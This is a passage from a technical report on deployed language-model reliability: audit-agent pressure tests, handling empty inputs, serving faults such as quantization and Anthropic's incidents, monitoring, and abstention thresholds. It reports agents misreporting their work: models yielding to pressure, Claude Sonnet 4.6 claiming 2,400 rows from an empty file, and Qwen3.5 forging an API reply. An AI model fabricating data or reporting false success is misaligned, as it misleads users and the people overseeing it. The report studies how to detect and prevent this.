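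Someone then disputed the estimate without offering new evidence. When the client's chief financial officer called it too high, the models lowered it in only 2 of the 371 trials. Lowering the estimate is the change that matters most in an audit, because it makes the client's profit look better. The six GPT-6 and Claude models also lowered their estimates in only 10 of 538 trials when the partner in charge of the audit or a fellow associate asked them to.

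Two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, gave in to the partner and lowered their estimates in all 38 trials and in 43 of 48 trials, respectively. The GPT-6 and Claude models were also less firm when the partner wanted a higher figure. They raised their estimates in 25% of trials, compared with 4% when the message only asked them to confirm or revise. A higher estimate is more cautious, but the documents didn't support it any better than a lower one.

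Hints of a reward made the models more careful. When the financial officer mentioned a future job for the auditor, the models referred the matter to someone senior in 611 of 742 trials. When an irrelevant sentence about moving offices replaced the hint, they did so in 40.

This is compatible with the results from empty files, because the conditions differed. The audit models were newer and had all the evidence they needed, and the only pressure on them was a single polite message. Perhaps most importantly, their reply form let them refer the matter upwards, while the research agents had orders not to stop. No experiment has yet tested these differences one at a time, but an operator can easily change the reply form.

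### Making room for an unfinished result

The output format should allow "could not complete" as a normal result, with a reason. Other software that expects an integer should also accept an empty value and pass the case to a person. The prompt should specify when the agent should persist and when it should stop, for example to retry a failed tool twice and then report the failure. Without a rule for retrying, an agent may give up after one temporary error.

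Each report should list the files and pages that the agent read, with the number of rows or pages in each. It should also note any estimated or simulated data beside the figures that depend on it, since readers may skip a section on limitations.

The operator also needs to check these statements against a record of what the agent did. Guo and colleagues define the failure in a way that works as a test. If $g$ is the task, $R$ the final report and $\tau$ the record of actions, and $\Phi$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the report is misleading when

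$$\Phi(R, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

The model's report makes a failed task look successful. Software can check simple cases, such as when a model claims to have opened a file but the log contains no successful read. Harder cases need human review. Yang and colleagues tried automated grading with a checklist for each task, but its accuracy stayed below 85% even with the full record.

The record must come from the software around the agent, because an agent can generate false evidence too. In one of the benchmark's tasks, Qwen3.5 had no key for an outside service, so it wrote a fake reply from that service, with a message number and usage statistics. A checker that accepted any text resembling a reply would have passed it.

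### A worked test with an empty file

Suppose a company uses an agent to write maintenance reports from sensor data. A tester copies a normal file, deletes every row except the headings, and asks for the usual report. The agent should respond that it could not complete the report because the file contains no readings.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed this test in one of the SciIntegrity-Bench runs. The original file had no rows, but the model reported loading 2,400, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that weren't in the file. A separate program that counts the rows in the original file would catch the error, but searching the log for "2400" would not, because the agent's own code had printed that number.

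The tester runs the empty file 60 times with the current prompt and 60 times with a revised prompt that allows an unfinished result. The complete file goes through the same number of runs, to check that the revision doesn't make the agent give up on good data. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| File | Result | Current prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reported that it could not complete | 20 | 51 |
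| Empty | Made up data and disclosed it | 28 | 8 |
| Empty | Made up data without disclosing it | 12 | 1 |
| Complete | Finished the report | 60 | 57 |
| Complete | Wrongly reported that it could not complete | 0 | 3 |

The revised prompt cuts undisclosed fabrication from 20% to about 2%, but the agent no longer writes 5% of the reports it could have written. That is probably a good trade for maintenance, where an invented reading could leave a failing machine in service. Even zero failures in 60 independent runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%.

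Software can count the rows first and return "no readings" for an empty file without calling the model, so the company doesn't need to rely on the prompt for this case. The tester should then try faults that a row count would miss, such as a file with one machine's readings removed, last month's data under this month's name, or a sensor that repeats the same value all week.

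## Finding errors caused by the serving system

A model can start giving more wrong answers even when nobody has changed the model, the prompt or the effort setting. The serving system may store the model's numbers at lower precision, batch a request with different requests, or pick tokens with a faulty shortcut. It may also lose part of the conversation, send a request to the wrong server, or switch to a fallback model without notice. These problems rarely produce an error message.

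### What lower precision does to answers and confidence

Models normally run on 16-bit numbers. Quantization stores those numbers in fewer bits, which saves memory and often time. With 4 bits, each number must be rounded to one of only 16 values, which shifts every token score a little. Most shifts are too small to change an answer, but a shift can reverse the order of two tokens whose scores were nearly tied.

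Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, served Llama-3.1-8B in several ways and compared the grades on 25,282 benchmark questions. The model got 42.4% right with 16-bit numbers. A grade "flips" when an answer goes from right to wrong or the reverse.

| Change to the serving system | Change in accuracy (points) | Grades that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same test run again) | +0.02 | 1.3% |
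| Another type of GPU | +0.14 | 2.7% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | +0.04 | 8.7% |
| 8-bit cache for the text so far | −0.79 | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% |

The two 8-bit versions flipped almost the same share of grades, but only the one with the 8-bit cache lost accuracy. In the other, gains and losses cancelled out.

The 4-bit version of a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 17.7% instead of 57.2%. Its score fell much less when the researchers spot-checked it in different serving software, which pointed to a bug in the first program rather than to rounding alone.

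Confidence doesn't necessarily fall with accuracy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) measured both for two very small models on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the chosen option as the confidence score. For the model with 0.6 billion parameters, the results were:

| Precision | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 68% | 49% | 0.18 |
| 8-bit | 67% | 49% | 0.18 |
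| 6-bit | 68% | 51% | 0.17 |
| 4-bit | 68% | 35% | 0.33 |
| 3-bit | 77% | 25% | 0.51 |

At 4 bits, the model lost 14 points of accuracy, but its confidence stayed the same. At 3 bits, it had its lowest accuracy and highest confidence. The model with 1.7 billion parameters degraded less, with its calibration error rising from 0.24 at 16 bits to 0.28 at 4 bits. Averaging the probabilities over four orders of the options reduced the smaller model's 4-bit error to 0.09, but this method takes four passes instead of one.

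Larger models show a weaker version of this pattern. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested four common 4-bit quantization methods on eight models with up to 8 billion parameters and nine question sets. Depending on the method, accuracy fell in 76% to 85% of the 72 model-and-question-set combinations, and calibration error rose in 58% to 67%. On the six sets where every question had an answer, one method lowered average accuracy from 72.3% to 69.5%, while confidence in wrong answers barely changed, from 70.7% to 71.0%.

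Decisions about whether to answer can change much more. In one of the question sets, the model must decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Some quantization methods use a small sample of text to set how they round. When that sample came from Wikipedia, the 4-bit models made the same decision as the originals only 74% of the time, and the share of questions they treated as answerable moved by 23 percentage points on average. A sample of mostly borderline questions raised the agreement to 85% and cut the shift to 10 points. Quantizing a model could therefore cause a large change in coverage for a product that abstains.

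Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, concluded that 4-bit and 8-bit quantization has a "generally minor" effect on calibration. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, and calibration tended to improve in Mistral-7B but stayed the same or got worse in two Qwen models. Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, also found that the effect varied between models. They reported that 4-bit quantization lowered the probability that models gave to the true answer, mostly on questions where their confidence was already low.

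These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Yang and colleagues counted how often calibration got worse, however slightly, while Singh and Sajjad judged the size of the changes. Calibration can also change little when accuracy falls a lot, if confidence falls too. In Singh and Sajjad's tests, 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 14% in accuracy and 13% in confidence when it classified toxic comments. The worst calibration figures come from one tiny model, and none of the four studies covers the large commercial models of 2026.

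Quantization may do less harm to the ranking of answers by confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at 5-bit and 16-bit precision. The AUROC of the model's token probabilities changed by at most 0.04 in each of four subjects, and the order of the subjects stayed the same. Under a more elaborate measure, which adjusts for question difficulty, arts and literature moved from last place to first. The study covered only one model and four subjects, but it suggests using AUROC to compare precisions.

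An operator who quantizes a model should refit any correction or threshold on graded answers from the quantized version. When *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) did this for three models, the error rate among the answers given stayed below the 10% limit at 16, 8 and 4 bits, although the share of questions answered changed. The operator should also refit software that stops a model's reasoning once the model seems confident. *BitCal-TTS* (2026) warns that a 4-bit model can look confident while its reasoning is still unreliable, so the software may stop it too soon.

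### How other people's requests can change an answer

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by 20 zeros and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it first subtracts the large number from itself and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A serving system processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the servers are. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the fastest way to split up a sum depends on the batch size. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores when the server load changes. The effect can be larger in models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of experts can depend on other users' requests.

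Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the likeliest token. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and they diverged further after that.

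Small rounding differences can quickly change the text a model generates. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changed only the batch size for three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters running in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The first generated token changed in 2.1% of cases, and by token 20 the two runs were on different tokens in 25%. With 32-bit numbers, no tokens changed. Khatri also trained probes to classify the input as, for example, spam or not spam. Their classifications changed in about 0.1% of cases when the two runs had produced the same tokens, and in 12.9% when the tokens differed. A confidence score that a probe reads from generated text can therefore change with the load on the server, mostly because the text has changed.

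These differences can grow larger during long reasoning. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a small reasoning model in 12 combinations of batch size, GPU type and GPU count. Across these combinations, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on AIME 2024, or nearly three of the 30 problems, and 1 point on a much larger set of mathematics questions.

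None of this shows that answers get worse when servers are busy. Kübler and colleagues tested four changes that should be harmless in theory, including a rerun and a different GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of grades flipped, with no significant loss of accuracy. Batch effects mainly make real faults harder to find, because some answers change every day even without a fault.

Operators can remove the variation by fixing the order of the additions. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, this made all 1,000 answers identical, but in a separate speed test it raised the time for a set of requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the extra time from about 62% to 34%, and *Detent* (2026) describes a method that runs at nearly normal speed. An operator who finds a fixed order too slow for customers could still use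 it in tests, where any changed answer would then be worth investigating. But such tests can miss faults that occur only in the faster production code.

### Three faults at Anthropic in August 2025

Few companies have described their serving faults in detail. Anthropic did so in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), which covers three bugs that overlapped in August and early September and unintentionally reduced quality.

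From 5 August, the first bug misrouted 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version able to read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The routing was "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misrouted answers were.

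The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. These servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who wrote in English might see a Thai word in the middle of a reply, or an obvious syntax error in code. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

The third bug was in the sampling step. Before drawing a token, Anthropic's software discards the least likely ones, which requires sorting probabilities spread over many chips. To save time, it used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results and could discard the most likely token.

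An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished at temperature zero, and they added the workaround. They later traced the problem to parts of the calculation that ran at different precisions and so sometimes ranked different tokens first. In late August 2025 they fixed that mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the approximate method. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had also affected some requests to two other models. The company then switched to exact sorting, which was slightly less efficient.

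A bug like this can make a good model produce confident errors. In the earlier example, the model gave Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. If the bug removes Canberra, the remaining probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and every answer is wrong. A confidence score calculated after this step would be 75% for Sydney, higher than the 60% the model originally gave the correct answer. Sydney's score would be only 30% if calculated from the model's original probabilities, so logging those is safer.

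In the same post the company wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." This describes the company's policy, but quality can still vary with load by accident. A load-balancing change increased the misrouting, and the sampling bug depended on batch size.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in its coding tool, Claude Code, and two related products. This time, two of the three changes worked as designed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that customers who used the models directly through the API were not affected.

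On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the tool seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster but gave slightly worse results on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the tool, but most users kept the new default, and many complained that the tool had become less intelligent. The company restored the old default on 7 April and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

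The second change, on 26 March, was an optimisation with a bug in it. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. If a user came back after more than an hour, the software was meant to delete the old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead it deleted reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was working on a task, even the reasoning from that task was lost. As the model lost more of the record of its decisions, users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

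The third change was also deliberate. On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Claude Opus 4.7, released that day, tended to write at length. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

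In this post Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models", but it didn't repeat the sentence about load. Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a company statement that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours". The statement attributed the Claude Code problems to the technical causes in the post.

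Both of Anthropic's statements can be literally true, since changing a default or a prompt leaves the model itself as it was. For someone who never opens the settings, though, the result is a product that thinks less. Lower effort also saves computing power, so the public record can't show how much that counted in the decision. (Switching to cheaper settings only at peak times is a separate practice.)

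### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic ran benchmarks and released changes to small groups first, but in both years users noticed the problems before the company understood them. In 2025, its evaluations were too noisy and didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that had gone wrong if users hadn't submitted them as feedback.

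In 2026, the tests did detect that lower effort worsened results, but Anthropic underestimated how much users would mind. The caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and it went unnoticed in code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. An unrelated change in how the program displayed thinking hid the bug in most sessions, even when the engineers tested the public version. Several weeks of testing the word limit showed no drop in scores on the evaluations Anthropic had chosen.

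The fault was hard to detect partly because it affected few requests at first. Suppose accuracy on affected requests fell by 50 percentage points (an invented figure). Average accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points when 0.8% of requests were affected, but by 8 points when 16% were. A test that would catch the fault at its worst could therefore easily miss it for the first three weeks.

Suppose a team wants to detect a fall from 80% to 77%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall, which correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84. If the team asks one random set of questions before the change and another set after it, each set needs about

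$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80\times0.20+0.77\times0.23)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}900$$

questions. A fall of 0.4 points would take about 158,000 questions in each set.

Much of that effort goes into cancelling out luck, because one set may happen to contain harder questions than the other. Asking the same questions both times removes this problem. A question that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, adds nothing to the difference, so only flipped grades create uncertainty. If $f$ is the share of grades that flip and $d$ is the fall in accuracy, then

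$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(f-d^2)}{d^2}$$

If 10% of grades flip (6.5% from right to wrong and 3.5% the other way), detecting a 3-point fall takes about 860 questions, each asked twice. If 5% flip, it takes about 430. If the two answers to each question were unrelated, 33.8% of grades would flip and the formula would give 2,900 again. Pairing therefore reduces the number of questions needed only to the extent that the model tends to get the same questions right each time.

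This method can detect small drops in accuracy. When Kübler and colleagues tested the 8-bit cache, accuracy fell by only 0.79 points, which many teams would dismiss as noise. But on the 25,282 questions, roughly 1,240 answers changed from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. If both directions were equally likely, an imbalance this large towards wrong answers would occur in about one in 60,000 tests. For Llama-3.3-70B, the same method detected a statistically significant fall of 0.3 points.

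The number of flips alone is a poor sign of harm, because the harmless 8-bit version in the table above flipped nearly as many grades as the harmful one. The useful check is whether more answers got worse than got better.

The researchers also suggest dropping questions that almost never flip. They asked Llama-3.1-8B 12,032 questions ten times each, with some randomness in the sampling, and found that 5,604 never flipped. Removing those cut the test by nearly half but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights. This works well for detecting small losses from rounding. For serving faults, it is wise to keep some very easy questions, because a server that drops the most likely token will fail those too, and a wrong answer to an easy question is a clear sign of a fault.

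### Watching a live system

The basic way to find serving errors is to send a fixed set of graded questions through the production system every day, with the same software version, prompt and settings that customers get. Anthropic now runs quality tests continuously on its production systems to catch such errors. Each question should start a new session, since sticky routing could otherwise keep the whole test on one healthy server. If the product stores complete answers for reuse, the test has to bypass that store so that it grades new answers. A few test conversations should be long and include a break of more than an hour, because the caching bug appeared only after a break of that length.

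Daily testing needs a stricter alarm threshold, because a 5% risk of a false alarm each day would give the operator one about every 20 days. Lowering the risk to 0.1% raises the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point fall from about 860 to 1,900, if 10% of grades flip. Keeping the smaller set and running a second test whenever the first suggests a fall uses fewer questions overall.

Results should be split by route and version. If one group of servers gets 30% right and the rest get 80%, a few dozen questions sent to each group will show it. In the overall average, a group that handles 0.8% of traffic would be almost invisible. Even with paired questions, the 0.4-point fall would take about 12,000 of them if 2.4% of grades flipped. For every reply, including those to real users, the log should record:

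- the model that produced the answer, not just the one that the software requested
- the server group, type of hardware and numerical precision
- the effort setting and the version of the system prompt
- whether the system used a fallback or shortened the conversation

The first item exposes a silent fallback. With many groups, some will look bad by chance, so the operator should confirm a suspicious result with new questions before acting on it.

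Customers of a closed API usually can't see most of these details. A fixed model name doesn't rule out changes, because a provider can alter the configuration behind the name without considering it a different model (*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, 2026). Customers can look for such changes by repeatedly requesting the same few tokens and tracking their probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used this method to detect changes as small as a single step of further training, at low cost. However, only 23% of the endpoints it could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned probabilities.

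Tests that use only the output text are weaker. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three such tests on quantized models, and none could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral. Any method of this kind shows only that something has changed, so the customer still needs graded questions to find out whether the answers got worse.

Providers' status pages help only a little. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed a potential issue with three parts of its API. The first notice gave no cause and didn't specify whether replies were slow, failing or wrong.

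Between graded tests, the operator can watch signals that need no grading. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), alarms based on failed requests don't go off when a model's behaviour drifts, because every request still succeeds. The paper recommends tracking the length of replies, their similarity to earlier ones and measures of how well they serve users. A sudden rise in unexpected characters, such as Thai script in English replies, is also easy to track, and Anthropic has added a test for it.

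The same dashboard should show average confidence, split by route like the other metrics. A sudden change in confidence is a good reason to run the graded test early. But steady confidence is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, as the smallest model's results at 4 bits showed.

Staged releases limit the damage from faults that get past the tests. The operator gives the new version to a small share of users, asks the old and new versions the same test questions, and waits before expanding the release. The wait must be long enough for slow problems to appear, including those that occur only after a session has been idle or when traffic is heavy. Anthropic released to small groups first, but this didn't stop the 2025 bugs because its evaluations didn't reveal them. After the 2026 problems, the company promised waiting periods, gradual releases and a broader set of tests for any change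 that might make the model less capable. It also said it would test every change to Claude Code's system prompt separately on each model and have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get.

User reports are noisy, but in both incidents they were the first sign of trouble. A feedback button that attaches the request's log entry makes them much more useful, as long as the user agrees to share the conversation. Fifty complaints about "worse answers" don't identify a cause, but if 40 of them come from a server group that handles 1% of traffic, the operator can start by checking that group. Sending the failed requests to another group with the same model then helps to distinguish a serving fault from a question that the model always gets wrong. Each request should go to both groups several times, since some answers will change by chance.

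## Setting the threshold for answering

An operator who has tested a configuration and corrected its confidence score still has to decide how high the score must be before the system answers. That depends mostly on how much harm a wrong answer does, which the operator can't learn by testing the model.

### The rule

The rule for a deployed system is the same as in abstention training. If a correct answer earns 1, an error costs $L$ and abstaining earns 0, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average. This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

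$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The threshold is therefore 50% for $L = 1$, 75% for $L = 3$ and 90% for $L = 9$.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described this rule for pattern recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises the rule as abstaining when the expected cost of classifying is higher than the cost of rejecting. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.25, the system should reject any input with more than a 25% chance of error, which is equivalent to the 75% threshold for $L = 3$.

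We find $L$ by comparing each outcome with what happens when the system declines. For example, a support service might pass declined questions to its staff. If a correct answer saves \$4 of staff time and a wrong one costs \$36 more than passing the question on, $L$ is 36/4, or 9. The value changes if handing over becomes more expensive, as it may at peak traffic. It can also differ from question to question.

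### Applying the rule to 100 answers

Suppose a calibrated system has prepared answers to 100 questions. Forty have a score of 95%, and 38 of those are right. Thirty have a score of 80% (24 right), 20 have a score of 60% (12 right) and ten have a score of 30% (3 right). The last three columns give the total value for each error cost:

| Lowest score answered | Coverage | Errors | Value, L = 1 | Value, L = 3 | Value, L = 9 |
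|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 2 | 36 | 32 | 20 |
| 80% | 70% | 8 | 54 | 38 | −10 |
| 60% | 90% | 16 | 58 | 26 | −70 |
| 30% | 100% | 23 | 54 | 8 | −130 |

The highest total in each column occurs at the threshold given by the rule. With $L = 1$, the system should answer everything above 50%, for a total of 58. With $L = 3$ it should stop at 75%, for a total of 38, and with $L = 9$ at 90%, for a total of 20. At the 90% threshold it declines 60 questions, which avoids 21 errors but loses 39 correct answers.

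A slightly wrong threshold does little harm when the penalty for errors is small. With $L = 1$, also answering the questions that score 30% lowers the total only from 58 to 54. With $L = 9$, answering one extra row of questions turns a gain of 20 into a loss of 10.

### What an overconfident score does to the threshold

The rule depends on the true chance of being right, but the operator has only a score. In the earlier example of 200 answers, 100 had a score of 95%, but only 80 of those were right. With $L = 9$, those 100 answers clear the 90% threshold and earn $80 - 9 \times 20 = -100$, so the system would have done better to decline everything. Correcting the scores would have lowered these to about 80%, below the threshold, and the system would have declined to give those answers.

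The same overconfidence does no harm with $L = 3$, because the true accuracy of 80% is still above the 75% threshold. Overconfidence affects the decision to answer only when the threshold lies between the score and the true accuracy, which is most likely when the penalty for errors is large.

Underconfidence also loses points. A system that gets 95 of 100 questions right but gives every answer a score of 70% would decline them all at $L = 3$, giving up $95 - 3 \times 5 = 80$ points.

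*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on image classification, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. Similarly, an operator of a language model might set one threshold for billing questions and another for legal ones.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) measured how much the correction matters for language models. One experiment used the open model OLMo 3 7B, with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer and a threshold of 75%. The confidence score came from asking the model whether its own answer was true.

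| Graded answers used to correct the score | Average value per question |
|---|---|
| None | −0.887 |
| 100 | −0.042 |
| 200 | +0.023 |
| 2,540 | +0.036 |

Without a correction, the threshold led to a large loss. A correction based on 100 graded answers removed most of that loss, and 200 answers were enough for a small gain. The number an operator needs will depend on the model and the questions.

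The graded answers must also come from questions like those the system will face. Moon corrected the scores of 12 versions of small open models on TriviaQA, then applied the 75% threshold to PopQA. On average, the models answered 29% of the questions and did worse than if they had abstained throughout. A correction fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious, but it did not make the models do worse than abstaining throughout.

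An operator can avoid the formula by trying every threshold on a set of graded answers and keeping the one with the highest total value. This works with uncorrected scores because the method depends only on their order. The chosen threshold will look better on those answers than it is, so the operator should check its value on a second set.

### Telling the model what an error costs

A model given the penalty for an error could, in principle, apply the rule itself. The researchers who showed that common tests reward guessing have proposed an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in each test question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), using four models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026, when they ran the queries.

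Each model answered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first with no scoring rule and then with error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The researchers expressed each penalty as a reward for abstaining, which creates the same incentive. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

They also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. When errors carried no penalty, abstaining had no benefit, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

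Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check, then with it:

| Model | No rule stated, accuracy | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

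Without a stated rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.36, but its wrong answers also fell, from about 47% of the questions to about 15%, judging by the published scores. A developer who judged the check by accuracy would have rejected it. With the rule stated, the check raised every score, including at the two higher penalties for wrong answers.

The gains at $L = 0$ deserve some caution, because the check used there was a different procedure that never abstained. A penalty would also have favoured the check even if the models hadn't known about it. With a penalty of 1 point per error that the models weren't told about, the check raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.21. Stating the rule lets a cautious model guess when errors carry no penalty, so its caution no longer lowers its accuracy. For example, with no rule stated, GPT-5-mini got 16.0%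 of the questions right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When told to always give a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at $L = 3$ and $L = 9$, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. An operator could put the threshold in the system prompt, but other experiments suggest that models follow such instructions poorly. Moon gave 12 versions of small open models a threshold of 75%. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50%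 to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The added line affected abstention far more than the threshold did, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is applying the threshold.

Larger models have the same weakness. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100, but models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini hardly changed how often they abstained. Telling the models to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

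The researchers then applied the threshold in software outside the models, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, when the penalty for an error was 10 or more, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with a calibration error of 50 points. Applying the threshold in software helped, but the models' stated confidence still needed correcting.

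### Choosing a threshold from an error limit

Some operators can't quantify the harm of an error but do have a limit, such as wrong answers to no more than 10% of questions. Conformal methods use held-out graded answers to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate within the limit, without assuming that the scores are calibrated. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applied these methods to language models, and *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) extended them to systems that sample several lines of reasoning.

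The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect $n$ graded questions that played no part in building the score.
2. For each possible threshold $\lambda$, count the questions that the system would answer wrongly, $W(\lambda)$. A higher threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so this count never rises as the threshold goes up.
3. Choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{W(\lambda)}{n} \le \alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

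where $\alpha$ is the error limit. With 200 questions and a limit of 10%, the right-hand side is 0.0955, which allows at most 19 wrong answers. The counts might look like this:

| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Wrong, share of all 200 | Wrong, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 170 | 36 | 18% | 21% |
| 60% | 150 | 26 | 13% | 17% |
| 70% | 130 | 19 | 9.5% | 15% |
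| 80% | 100 | 10 | 5% | 10% |

Of these four thresholds, the method picks 70%.

The limit is 19 errors rather than 20 because the method allows for the next answer being wrong. It treats the 200 graded questions and the next user's question as if they had been shuffled together, so any of the 201 is equally likely to be the new one. If the new answer is also wrong, 19 errors become 20 in 201, which is just under 10%. Starting from 20 would give 21 in 201, which is over. For the same reason, a 1% limit on the error rate needs at least 99 graded questions, and with exactly 99, every graded answer must be correct.

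### What the guarantee covers

The threshold guarantees that the chance of answering the next question wrongly is at most $\alpha$, averaged over the possible sets of graded questions. This guarantee holds for any confidence score, even a badly overconfident one, because the threshold comes from observed errors.

With a poor confidence score, the system can still meet its error limit, because always abstaining meets any limit, but it answers too few questions to be useful. Gu and colleagues prove that abstaining improves accuracy only if right answers clear the threshold more often than wrong ones do. Scores that take only a few values can also lead to too much abstaining. In the earlier example of 200 answers, the group with the highest score contained 20 errors, one more than the limit allowed, so the method would have abstained on every question.

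The error limit applies to all questions, including those the system declines to answer. When Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on hard competition mathematics with a 10% limit, the system answered 55% of the questions and got 9.4% of all questions wrong. This met the limit, but about 17% of the answers it gave were wrong, and a user who sees only those answers would probably consider 17% the real error rate. The method still helped a great deal, since without abstention the system got 47% of the questions wrong.

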